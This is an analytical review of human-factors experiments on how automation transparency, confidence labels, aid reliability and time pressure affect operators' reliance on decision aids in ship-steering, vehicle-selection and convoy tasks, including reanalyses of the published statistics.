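The researchers argue that the explanation increased compliance, particularly with advice to turn left against the usual rule. But every student received the explanation, so the comparison is with an experiment from 2020. Caskade did not take the rules into account in that experiment, so the algorithm changed as well as the instructions. Pharmer and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for compliance with left-turn advice in the 2020 experiment, 63% in one place and 48% in another, perhaps because they counted different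 trials. Compliance rose substantially if the right comparison is 48%, but not at all if it is 63%.

Students in the new experiment also followed wrong advice 68% of the time, almost as often as they followed correct advice. This isn't surprising, because an explanation that is the same for every decision can't show which recommendations are wrong, whereas the bar graphs in the vehicle task can.

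The second experiment tested confidence by showing half of the 56 students a percentage beside each recommendation. Caskade was wrong on eight of the 32 turns, and its errors and stated confidence both depended on the difficulty of the problem.

| Difficulty | Number of turns | Stated confidence | Advice correct | Advice followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
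| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

Students who saw the confidence figures followed 75.3% of the advice, compared with 72.2% for those who did not. The Bayes factor was 0.32, which means the data were about three times as likely if the figures had no effect as if they had one. The figures also made no reliable difference to trust or to how safely the ships passed each other.

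Students with confidence information followed 60.6% of the wrong advice, and students without it followed 51.3%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the Bayes factor of 0.45 is only weak evidence against a difference. With just eight wrong recommendations per person, the experiment can't rule out that confidence information increased misuse. The average rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.44 with confidence information and 0.63 without it, so there is no sign that the information helped students tell correct from incorrect advice.

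Even an ideal operator would have gained very little from confidence information. By the earlier formula, an operator whose own check has a d′ of 0.5, close to what the students achieved, would make 75.1% of decisions correctly without confidence information and 75.8% if they believed Caskade's figures. Those figures covered a range of only 15 percentage points, while the actual accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. Perfectly accurate figures would have raised the share of correct decisions to 76.4%. An experiment with 28 people in each group had almost no chance of detecting such small gains.

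The students may also have already known some of what the confidence figure showed. The two groups together followed less advice on hard problems, and Pharmer and colleagues infer that they had learned from feedback that Caskade made more mistakes on these. A student without a confidence figure could still notice that a problem was hard.

Pharmer and colleagues expected people to rely more on the aid when a problem was hard, since that is when they most need help. Instead, the students relied on it less for hard problems, even though they had chosen neither to ignore the aid nor to follow it blindly. A low confidence figure could have strengthened this tendency but apparently did not.

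### Confidence when other tasks compete for attention

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people performed better with graded alarms than with simple ones. A simple alarm indicates only whether a reading is acceptable or too high, while a graded one might add a category for "potentially too high". Tatasciore and colleagues point out that Wiczorek and Manzey's participants also had another task to do without automation, which may have given them less time to verify each alarm and made them depend more on its stated certainty. Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's study and in Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment had no such task, and confidence labels brought no overall gain in either study.

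An invented example shows how a second task could determine whether a graded alarm helps. Suppose that an alarm sounds 40 times in a shift, that 20 of the alarms are real, and that a second task leaves the operator time to investigate only half of them. With a simple alarm, the operator has to choose at random and finds about ten real problems. If a graded alarm gives 20 strong warnings, of which 18 are real, and 20 weak ones, of which two are real, the operator can find 18 by investigating the strong warnings. An operator with no other task could investigate all 40 and find every problem with either alarm.

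The graded alarm may also help the operator do better on the other task. If the operator in this example stopped investigating weak warnings, they would miss two real problems but save half of the time. An experiment that measured only how accurately people responded to the alarm would record this as a small loss.

Confidence can be useful in driving for another reason. According to Pharmer and colleagues, studies by Kunze and colleagues and by Beller and colleagues found benefits when automated vehicles communicated their uncertainty to the driver. A driver who learns that the automation is uncertain can watch the road and get ready to take over. That precaution is worthwhile even if the automation turns out to be right, so the driver doesn't have to work out whether it is wrong. In the ship and vehicle tasks, the operator has no such intermediate option and must either follow the advice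 or reject it.

These studies don't show how much the second task matters, because they also differ in other ways. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had an aircraft to fly, but they also received low-confidence advice that was usually wrong, and either could explain why the display helped them. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that independently varied the accuracy of low-confidence advice and whether people had a second task. If the second task explains the benefit, the null results from the dot, ship and vehicle tasks would be weak evidence about confidence displays in a working cockpit, where pilots rarely have only one thing to do.

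## What happened when operators received both cues?

Tatasciore and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had combined transparency with confidence information about each recommendation. They tested all four combinations of the two cues. Transparency helped operators tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but the confidence labels had no overall benefit. The cues did not reliably interact in their effect on accuracy, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate interaction.

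### How the experiment worked

The participants were 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20, who received course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. The experimenters randomly assigned 67 to see confidence labels and 64 to work without the labels. Everyone learned to do the missions by hand and practised on 20 without the aid. They then completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, in an order that varied between participants.

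The instructions described the Recommender as "only reasonably reliable" but did not say that it was right 75% of the time. Participants without labels had to learn this from the feedback after each mission. Those with labels knew the accuracy behind each label, so the groups also differed slightly in how well they knew the Recommender's overall reliability.

Participants rated their workload after every mission, and their trust in the aid and its usability after every block of 100 missions. Decision times are for correct decisions only.

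### Results for the four combinations

| | No labels, low transparency | No labels, high transparency | Labels, low transparency | Labels, high transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
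| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.3 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 61.1 |

The original article also reported hit rates averaged across the two groups, but it reversed them, giving 91% for low transparency and 86% for high. Those figures would mean that transparency made people reject more good advice. *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) swapped the two figures and changed nothing else. The hit rates for the separate groups, shown above, were already correct.

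Transparency increased d′ by 0.39 without labels and by 0.30 with them. It also made decisions faster, slightly reduced workload, and raised trust and usability. Tatasciore and colleagues write that it affected every outcome they measured, but it did not significantly change the correct rejection rate, which was 72% with low transparency and 73% with high.

In 100 missions without labels, operators rejected about 11 correct recommendations with low transparency and 7 with high transparency. They accepted about 7 incorrect recommendations with either display. Transparency therefore helped almost entirely by reducing disuse. Operators with high transparency could have detected every error the aid made from the bar graphs, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the incorrect recommendations.

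Operators also became more willing to agree with the advice, with the response criterion c falling from −0.23 to −0.40 in the group without labels. When the advice was wrong, this shift nearly cancelled the benefit of better discrimination.

Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may encourage over-reliance on incorrect advice. With high transparency, their operators were more inclined to agree with the advice, but misuse did not increase. This shift was an improvement if both kinds of error are equally serious. By the earlier calculation, an ideal operator's c would be about −0.61 at the sensitivity operators had with low transparency and −0.50 at the sensitivity they had with high transparency. Operators were too reluctant to agree under both displays, but less so with high transparency. Greater agreement could still be harmful in work where accepting bad advice is much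 worse than rejecting good advice.

The aid helped little when transparency was low. Judging from the hit and correct rejection rates, the group without labels chose the right vehicle on about 82% of these missions, compared with 84% of practice missions without any aid. The group with labels scored about 83%, compared with 82% in practice. Both groups reached about 86.5% with high transparency. The comparisons with practice are rough because participants had less experience then, and the practice missions may have been easier or harder than the later ones.

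### How strong is the evidence against an interaction?

Transparency increased d′ by 0.39 without labels and by 0.30 with them, so the interaction is −0.09, slightly in the direction of redundancy. The article reports that the interaction was not significant but gives no margin of error. The reanalysis below derives one from the published means and t values.

The t values for the gains of 0.39 and 0.30 are 3.72 and 3.25, which imply standard errors of 0.105 and 0.092. Because the two groups contain different people, the standard error of the difference between the gains is √(0.105² + 0.092²), or 0.14. The difference is 0.30 − 0.39, or −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to +0.18.

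At the lower end of that interval, the labels would remove almost all of transparency's benefit, and at the upper end they would increase it by nearly half. The experiment had 80% power to detect an interaction of about 0.39, which is as large as the whole effect of transparency without labels. It would probably have missed the much smaller interactions calculated earlier for ideal and invented operators.

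An equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which runs from about −0.32 to +0.14. If 0.2 is the smallest interaction that would matter to a designer, the data rule out amplification that large but not redundancy that large.

Bayes factors lead to a similar conclusion. The data favour no interaction over amplification by about 2.5 to 1, but barely distinguish no interaction from redundancy, at 1.1 to 1. Both rival hypotheses treat smaller interactions as more likely, using half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The evidence is modest, and it comes from rounded means.

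Hit rates came closest to showing an interaction. Transparency raised them by 6 percentage points without labels and by 4 with labels, a difference that Tatasciore and colleagues call marginal (p = 0.05). The test statistic implies that the difference was about 2.5 points before rounding. The labelled group had a slightly higher hit rate than the unlabelled group when transparency was low, but both groups reached 91% when it was high, which is the pattern redundant cues would produce.

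A ceiling effect does not obviously explain why transparency raised hits less when labels were present. Transparency eliminated about 40% of misses without labels and 31% with them, so its effect was proportionally smaller as well. The gain is also larger without labels when hit rates are converted to z scores, as in d′. But hits were only one of eight outcomes that the experimenters tested for an interaction. If there were no real interactions and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value of 0.05 or lower would be about one in three.

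Most of the other outcomes also suggest redundancy. The changes in d′, c, decision time, trust and usability were smaller with labels than without, although the change in workload was slightly larger and the change in correct rejections was the same. These outcomes overlap too much to count as separate pieces of evidence, but together they are hard to reconcile with strong amplification.

The effects of transparency on decision speed and trust did not differ significantly between the groups with and without labels. Transparency made decisions 0.7 seconds faster on average in the labelled group and 1.25 seconds faster in the other group. In the article's follow-up tests, the gains in speed and trust were significant only in the group without labels, but this does not show that the labels cancelled these benefits.

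### How operators used the labels

Operators did pay attention to the labels. Within the labelled group, they responded differently on "somewhat confident" and "highly confident" missions.

| | Low transparency, somewhat confident | Low transparency, highly confident | High transparency, somewhat confident | High transparency, highly confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 89% | 89% | 93% |
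| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.76 | 1.60 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.17 | −0.48 | −0.29 | −0.57 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 12.2 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.58 | 4.37 | 4.36 | 3.98 |

Two of the decision times, 10.8 and 11.8 seconds, appear to be switched in the article. The order above fits the averages and effect sizes Tatasciore and colleagues report for decision time, but the printed order does not. Their correction does not mention these figures.

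Operators were more likely to accept the Recommender's advice, right or wrong, when it was "highly confident" than when it was "somewhat confident". The hit rate was 4 percentage points higher under both displays, and the correct rejection rate was 12 points lower with low transparency and 8 points lower with high transparency. Response bias shifted by about 0.3 toward accepting the advice, but sensitivity, which measures how well operators told right advice from wrong, did not differ significantly.

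This shift was in the right direction but too small. By the earlier calculation, an ideal operator with a d′ of 1.8 would move c by 1.0 between the two kinds of mission, about three times as far as these operators did. A shift of 0.3 still raises the share of correct decisions by about one percentage point, compared with 1.8 points for the ideal shift.

Even the ideal operator would gain only about 0.19 in d′ from the labels over a whole block, and the experiment had little chance of detecting so small a gain. Because different people worked with and without labels, the labels would have had to change average d′ by about 0.43 to give an 80% chance of detection. Finding no overall benefit is therefore weak evidence that the labels are useless in this task.

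Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the labels had little overall effect because the two kinds of mission were equally common and their effects roughly balanced. The labels were random within correct and incorrect advice, so the hit and correct rejection rates of the group without labels are a fair baseline for comparing these effects in both kinds of mission.

With low transparency, the baseline was 85% for hits and 72% for correct rejections. When the automation was "somewhat confident", the hit rate stayed at 85% and the correct rejection rate rose only to 74%. When it was "highly confident", the hit rate rose to 89% and the correct rejection rate fell to 62%. Operators seem to have relaxed more in response to high confidence than they grew suspicious in response to low confidence.

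Per 100 missions, these changes amount to about 1.8 more correct acceptances and about 0.5 fewer errors caught on "highly confident" missions. On "somewhat confident" missions, operators caught 0.4 more errors. The labels therefore produced a small gain in correct decisions and almost no change in the total number of errors caught.

With high transparency, "highly confident" had a weaker effect relative to the baseline, and "somewhat confident" had a slightly stronger one. "Somewhat confident" lowered the hit rate from 91% to 89% and raised the correct rejection rate from 73% to 75%. "Highly confident" raised the hit rate to 93% and lowered the correct rejection rate to 67%. All these differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

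### Did low confidence direct attention to the graphs?

If anything, transparency improved accuracy more on "highly confident" missions, whereas the attention account predicts that it will help mainly on "somewhat confident" ones. Transparency raised the hit rate by 4 points on both kinds of mission. It raised the correct rejection rate by 1 point on "somewhat confident" missions and 5 points on "highly confident" ones.

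Sensitivity rose by 0.23 on "somewhat confident" missions and by 0.41 on "highly confident" ones. The difference is −0.18, and the published test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −0.42 to +0.06. This makes a large effect in the predicted direction unlikely, although the "highly confident" figures depend on only five incorrect recommendations per block.

Complete substitution, in which operators use the label and ignore the graphs, does not fit the results either, because transparency raised their hit rate. With high transparency, they also took nearly ten seconds on average to make a correct decision about "highly confident" advice, which is longer than someone accepting it unchecked would usually need. The standard deviation was about four seconds, so some participants may still have accepted that advice unchecked.

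Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that transparency might also keep operators from trusting wrong advice labeled "highly confident". Operators correctly rejected 67% of this advice with high transparency, compared with 62% without it, but the researchers found no significant evidence that transparency changed the label's effect.

### Signs of amplification in workload and decision time

According to the article's abstract, transparency did not change the effects of confidence level, but the detailed results include one significant interaction (p = 0.01). Operators rated their workload higher on "somewhat confident" missions than on "highly confident" ones, by 0.21 points with low transparency and 0.38 points with high transparency.

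Decision times show a similar pattern. Operators took longer on "somewhat confident" missions than on "highly confident" ones, by 1.4 seconds with low transparency and 2.0 seconds with high transparency (interaction p = 0.07). The pattern also holds in proportional terms, as "highly confident" decisions were about 12% faster with low transparency and 17% faster with high transparency.

This could be a form of amplification, in which confidence labels affect operators' effort more when there are graphs to study. Operators might examine the graphs carefully when the aid is only somewhat confident and glance at them when it is highly confident. However, the extra effort on "somewhat confident" missions did not improve accuracy.

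The comparison with the group without labels complicates this interpretation. Transparency saved that group 1.25 seconds per correct decision, but it saved the labelled group only about 0.5 seconds on "somewhat confident" missions and 1.0 on "highly confident" ones. So labels did not increase the time saved on either kind of mission. People may have studied the graphs longer on "somewhat confident" missions, which would explain the smaller saving there, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

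Another explanation doesn't depend on how operators used the labels. The advice was wrong on 40% of "somewhat confident" missions but only 10% of "highly confident" ones, and correct rejections made up about 37% and 7% of the correct decisions, respectively. Rejecting advice may take longer because the operator has to find an error and work out whether it changes the result. If a correct rejection takes three seconds longer than a correct acceptance (an invented figure), correct decisions would take about 0.9 seconds longer on average on "somewhat confident" missions than on "highly confident" ones, even if operators never looked at the labels.

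The same problem affects the interactions. If high transparency sped up the acceptance of good advice more than the rejection of bad advice, it would widen the gap between the two kinds of mission, as happened in the experiment. To explain the whole interaction in decision time, high transparency would have to widen the gap between rejecting and accepting by about two seconds. To explain the interaction in workload, it would have to raise the perceived demand of missions with wrong advice by about half a point relative to those with correct advice.

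The participants without labels completed the same missions, so their results could help settle this. If they were also slower on the missions that were labelled "somewhat confident" for others, and the slowdown was larger with high transparency, the labels would not be the cause. Tatasciore and colleagues do not report that comparison, but their data are available on request.

The workload interaction may also be due to chance. The experimenters tested for interactions in eight outcomes across the two groups and six within the labelled group. If the 14 tests were independent and there were no real interactions, the chance of at least one p value of 0.01 or lower would be about one in eight. It seems better to treat the result as a reason for another experiment than as evidence that the cues amplify each other.

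### Averages that hide individual differences

Operators may also have used the cues in opposite ways, which the average would not show. The published t values imply that individual gains in d′ from transparency had a standard deviation of about 0.84 without labels and 0.76 with them, around twice the average gain. Much of this variation comes from measuring each person on a limited number of missions, which would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.46 even if everyone had the same underlying sensitivity and gained nothing from transparency. The rest reflects real differences between people, practice between the two blocks, or both.

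Operators seem likely to differ in how much transparency helps them. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment with a vehicle task like this one and three levels of transparency. More transparency improved accuracy for people with better attention control but did not help those with poorer control.

Confidence labels might therefore amplify transparency for some people and replace it for others. People with good attention control could use a "somewhat confident" label as a prompt to check the graphs, while those who struggle with the graphs might rely on the label alone. This is speculation, because the 2025 experiment did not include confidence labels and Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure attention control.

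### Features of the task that may have limited an interaction

Operators had no competing tasks. They averaged 10 to 12 seconds per correct decision, less than half of the 25 seconds available, so most of them probably had little need for a label to show them where to look. Tatasciore and colleagues accept that the cues might interact in the field, where operators have several tasks. They suggest that people short of time may find transparency especially useful for checking advice quickly.

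The random labels also removed one way the two cues could have amplified each other, because the graphs could not show why the aid's confidence was low. Over many missions, operators may have learned this and stopped using the cues together.

Random labels probably also made redundancy less likely. A real aid's confidence would often depend on information in the graphs, such as how close the vehicles' scores are, so even if this experiment found little redundancy, a real aid's cues might be more redundant.

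The graphs were also unusually informative, and an operator who read them perfectly would not have needed the confidence labels. With a less complete explanation, even a careful operator would remain uncertain after checking, so the labels could still influence the decision. The experiment tested only two levels of transparency, so it can't show whether labels would combine better with a partial explanation.

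Tatasciore and colleagues did not record where participants looked. An operator who ignored the graphs and one who studied them but missed the error would both count as having accepted bad advice. The difference matters particularly for the 33% of "highly confident" errors that operators accepted with high transparency. A stronger prompt to check might help operators who did not look at the graphs, but designers would need to improve the graphs for those who misread them.

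The wording and frequency of the labels could also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues chose words over numbers because words take less effort to interpret, but they note that users may misunderstand the categories. Even after training, operators might find "somewhat confident" more reassuring than 60%, which would be consistent with their weak response to that label. Low-confidence advice also appeared on half of all missions, so operators had little reason to treat a particular mission as unusual.

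*Automation transparency and automation confidence* attributes the contrast with McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots mainly to low-confidence advice, which was usually wrong in the pilots' task but usually right in the vehicle task. It proposes studying how people learn the accuracy behind each confidence level and adapt to it. Participants in the vehicle task had some opportunity to learn, since they received feedback after every decision, but "highly confident" advice was wrong only ten times in 200 missions.

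The participants were also students doing a simplified task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that experts in more realistic simulations have generally performed better with transparency too. But those experts often supervised automation and decided when to intervene, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time. An expert might also have outside knowledge, which these students lacked, that explains why an aid is uncertain.

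### Later experiments

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, the 2025 ship-steering study, tested case-by-case confidence again but covered only two of the four combinations. In its second experiment, both groups learned beforehand which factors the aid considered, and one group also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. Because both groups received the explanation, the experiment could not show whether it made the confidence figures more or less useful.

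Students who saw a low confidence figure had no graphs to check for the aid's mistake, so the study provides little evidence about whether confidence figures could help people use a more detailed explanation.

The ship study could test whether students used the figures from case to case. Confidence was lowest on hard problems, so students who used the figures should have shown a larger drop in reliance on those problems than students who did not see the figures. Pharmer and colleagues analysed compliance by group and difficulty, but report only that it fell with difficulty across the two groups. Their results therefore don't show whether students responded to the figures as clearly as operators in the vehicle task responded to the labels.

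*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) is closer in design because it varied transparency within participants in a vehicle task and gave only some of them a second cue. The second cue was feedback about inappropriate trust, not the aid's confidence. Transparency again improved accuracy, but the feedback neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of transparency.

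## Do other cues or working conditions make operators examine the explanation?

The attention account should also apply to cues other than confidence labels. If operators examine an explanation when they expect it to be worth the effort, as theories of supervisory monitoring predict, then a poor record for the aid or higher mission stakes should also make them examine the bar graphs. Researchers have combined transparency with several such cues and working conditions, mostly in the vehicle task. A cue can improve a decision only if it makes the operator examine the explanation, and the operator then notices any error and works out whether it makes the recommendation wrong.

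### An aid with a poor record

An aid's overall reliability resembles a confidence label that never changes. Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability in a 2023 experiment with 193 participants. Half used an aid that displayed accurate information on 65% of 120 missions, and half used one that was accurate on 90%. The instructions described the first as "only reasonably reliable" and the second as "highly reliable", without giving the percentages. About half of each group had the high-transparency display. The others had a medium-transparency display, which showed bar graphs of the aid's final scores but no symbols or amounts for the factors behind them.

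| | Less reliable aid (65%) | More reliable aid (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, medium transparency | about 83% | about 93% |
| Hit rate, high transparency | about 93% | about 95% |
| Correct rejection rate, medium transparency | about 67% | 67% |
| Correct rejection rate, high transparency | 76% | 65% |

"About" marks estimates from the published averages and test statistics.

With medium transparency, participants had far fewer hits when the aid was less reliable. With high transparency, this difference nearly disappeared (interaction F = 13.2, p < 0.001). Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller graphs let people judge each recommendation on its merits, so they no longer rejected good advice because of the aid's poor record. This conclusion may overstate the reduction in disuse, because to score a hit, participants also had to judge correctly whether the displayed information was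 accurate.

High transparency did not prevent misuse of the more reliable aid. Participants rejected 65% of its incorrect advice, compared with 76% for the less reliable aid. Its errors were just as visible in the graphs, so participants who compared the graphs with the map equally carefully for both aids should have found about the same proportion of errors. Participants also made correct decisions faster with the more reliable aid (14.3 seconds on average, compared with 17.2), and they were fastest when it was also highly transparent. Differences between the missions don't explain these results, because the effects were the same or stronger in an analysis of only the 90 missions, out of 120, that were identical for both aids.

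It seems likely that people examined the graphs less when they trusted the aid, but they may have examined them just as closely and, sensibly, wanted stronger evidence before rejecting a reliable aid's advice. By the earlier formula, an ideal operator whose check always has a d′ of 2.15 would reject 78% of the incorrect advice from an aid that is right 65% of the time, but only 52% from one that is right 90% of the time. That drop is more than twice the one in the experiment, even though the operator's checking doesn't change. These figures are rough because some of the missions with inaccurate information still had the right recommendation. Faster decisions could also reflect less hesitation rather than less checking.

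The hit rates don't show whether participants read the graphs. With the more reliable aid, someone who never looked at them and always answered that the information was accurate and Plan A was right would have had a hit rate of at least 90%. Gegoff and colleagues accept that they could not distinguish people who skipped the graphs from people who read them without understanding them. The drop in correct rejections is also uncertain, because the more reliable aid gave each participant at most 12 incorrect recommendations and the reported p value of 0.02 is one-sided (a two-sided test would give about 0.04).

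In the same table, high transparency helped more when people had reason to doubt the advice, as the attention account predicts. With the less reliable aid, it raised hits by about 10 points and correct rejections by about 9. With the more reliable aid, it raised hits by about 2 points and did not raise correct rejections. A poor record and a good explanation may therefore have amplified each other, with distrust leading people to check the advice and the graphs helping them do so correctly.

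That reading is also uncertain, because hits had little room to rise with the more reliable aid and the interaction in correct rejections was not significant. The test statistic implies that transparency's benefit was 11 points larger with the less reliable aid, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +25. Gegoff and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency and found no interaction. In one, people managing a swarm of vehicles accepted more advice without verifying it when the aid was right 90% of the time than when it was right 70% of the time, and they misused the more reliable aid more. This supports the idea that a good record reduces checking, but not that transparency changes the size of that reduction.

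### Other reasons to look

Mission difficulty more clearly influences what people look at. In the two experiments of Tatasciore and colleagues' *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could choose their display asked for high transparency on 41% of missions overall, and more often when a mission seemed hard. In the second experiment, 63% of those who ever asked for it said they based the choice on difficulty, for example when several factors affected the vehicles.

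In the first experiment, participants chose a display before they saw any advice, so those who looked at the graphs because a mission was hard were probably seeking help with the calculation. That is not quite the same as looking for the aid's mistakes because the advice is doubtful, which the attention account requires.

Higher stakes had no clear effect on this choice. Participants asked for high transparency on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and on 37% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in an earlier vehicle experiment with the same kind of bonus, by contrast, people verified more advice when the stakes were higher and also rejected more of the incorrect advice. That experiment found both more checking and better decisions, but the later failure to find an effect of stakes makes its result hard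 to rely on.

Being able to choose the display did not make decisions more accurate. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 91% when participants could choose, 92% when the experimenters assigned high transparency and 88% when they assigned low transparency, but d′ did not differ between the three conditions. Participants accepted more good advice mainly because they were more inclined to agree with the aid.

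This is a weak test of whether looking at the explanation helps, since high transparency did not reliably improve d′ in either experiment, even when participants had no choice of display. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview in the first experiment, or the mixing of both displays within a block, had interfered with the benefit, so they removed both features from the second. In that experiment, d′ did not differ between the displays among people using them in their first block of 50 missions, but it was higher with high transparency than with low among people using them in their third. People may therefore need practice before the graphs help them, in which case a cue that sends beginners to the graphs will achieve little at first.

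A recommendation may discourage people from examining the display. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff and colleagues had 142 students each complete 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Some students saw only the map and the weights, and others also saw a medium or high level of additional information. After each choice, the students with additional information said whether that information was accurate. Their judgments were correct on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but amounts to less than one mission in 60.

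Decision times are consistent with this. The published averages imply that removing the recommendation slowed correct decisions by about two seconds for students with the additional information and hardly at all for those without it. That interaction was not significant (p = 0.09), but we would expect it if people spent the extra time on the graphs. But without a recommendation they also had to choose a vehicle themselves, so they may not have spent that time looking for errors.

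If they did study the graphs more, they didn't benefit more from them. With recommendations, students who had the additional information chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, about 5 percentage points more than those without it. Without recommendations, students with the information chose correctly on 86% of missions, not significantly more than those without it. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.28), so the two gains may not really differ, and Gegoff and colleagues go too far in concluding that the information helps only alongside a recommendation. The results do count against their original prediction that the graphs would be more useful without a recommendation.

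A designer could also tell people to check. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of transparency, as discussed in the previous section. Either the participants did not check more, or their extra checks did not help.

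Unlike a confidence label, the feedback doesn't single out the missions on which the aid is most likely to be wrong. Under the invented figures used earlier for operators with labels, a reminder that raised checking from 70% to 80% of missions would help people catch about two more errors per 100 missions with either display. An experiment that compares different groups of people could easily miss a gain that small. The null result is therefore better evidence against a large effect of general reminders than against the attention account.

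### Less time to look

Under time pressure, transparency graphs that save calculation should help more, but operators in a hurry may stop reading them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. Operators in the experiment with confidence labels took 10 to 12 seconds on average to make a correct decision, so the 12-second limit probably cut many decisions short.

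Participants used the aid less accurately under the 12-second limit and rated their workload higher. Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure affects how people process the fuller display. An equal benefit at both time limits would also fit the simpler explanation that the graphs and the extra time help independently.

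Competing tasks seem to have a similar effect. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft in which participants also had to do another task without automation. Transparency did not offset the negative effect of this extra task either.

Both results show that being busy is not enough to make transparency more valuable. This bears on the suggestion that the two cues might interact in the field, where operators are busier than students in a laboratory. But neither experiment included a cue showing which recommendations most needed checking. The earlier calculations suggest that a confidence label is most useful when an operator has time to examine only some of the missions, and the 12-second limit would be a good condition for testing this. Another reason to test it is that graded alarms seemed to help people who had a second task.

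### Explanations that include uncertainty

Messages about uncertainty in the environment are more like confidence labels, because they vary from one recommendation to the next. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with the help of an agent that proposed a first and a second plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The highest level added the agent's predictions and its uncertainty about them.

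Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. The agent was wrong on three of the eight missions at each level because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. An explanation is particularly useful when the operator knows something the aid does not. However, Mercado and colleagues added the predictions and the uncertainty together, so the improvement at the highest level can't be attributed to either one alone.

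In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) made uncertainty a separate step in transparency. With more transparency, participants performed better and calibrated their trust better, but took longer to respond. Their workload did not increase significantly. According to the 2018 review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, performance was best when the display included uncertainty.

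We would expect slower and better decisions if displayed uncertainty prompted people to study the explanation. But extra text also takes longer to read, and Stowers and colleagues attribute the delay to this. Their experiment had no condition that showed uncertainty without the agent's reasoning, so we can't tell whether either made the other more useful.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluates a similar interface, reports that operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface as transparency increased, which may mean they paid more attention to those parts. However, they seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies, also warns that showing uncertainty may reduce usability and trust. A report by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, notes that the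 findings conflict, because Mercado and colleagues found higher usability ratings with reasoning and uncertainty. Lower trust would not be a drawback if it made people check doubtful advice, but these ratings don't show whether it did.

Other studies in the 2018 review found that such additions either had no benefit or did harm. In one, people monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasoning better when its display included predictions, but adding its uncertainty to the display brought no further improvement.

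In another study, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Depending on the condition, RoboLeader gave no reason, a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", or the same reason with the age of the information, such as "1 hour". The reason alone made participants less complacent and improved their choice of route. Participants who also saw the age of the information did about as badly as those who received no reason, and they reported more trust in the agent than those who saw the reason alone.

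This resembles the earlier example of an aid with six-hour-old weather data, where knowing the data's age was supposed to help the operator. Participants in the convoy study had no information about the alternative route, so they had little to check the report against. The review adds that the age was ambiguous. An hour-old report might be recent for a blocked road but out of date for fog. A label that people have been trained to read as 60% is less ambiguous, but the convoy study shows that a cue about an explanation's quality can make people use the explanation less well.

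A second convoy experiment gave participants information about both routes. When RoboLeader gave reasons, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were less prone to complacency did better than those who were more prone to it. The two groups did not differ in complacent behaviour when RoboLeader gave no reasons.

### From looking to a better decision

There is reasonable evidence that cues affect whether operators examine the explanation, though it varies with the cue. People asked for the fuller display on missions they found hard, and in the swarm experiment they checked less of the advice when the aid was more reliable. The effect of stakes is inconsistent, and a general reminder to check had no visible benefit. None of these experiments measured whether a confidence label on a particular recommendation makes people examine its explanation more closely.

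People can also find most errors when the task makes them look. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment with and without recommendations, the additional information contained an error on 35% of missions. Participants with recommendations must have noticed at least about 80% of these errors, even if all their wrong judgements fell on those missions. They had 60 seconds for each mission and knew they would have to say whether the information was accurate, so they would probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use. Ability also matters, since *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* found that only people with better attention control benefited from transparency.

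On half of the missions with an error in that experiment, the aid still recommended the right vehicle. An operator who noticed every error and rejected the advice each time would therefore have been right on 82.5% of missions, the same as one who accepted every recommendation. To do better than that, an operator who notices an error has to work out whether it is large enough to change which vehicle is best.

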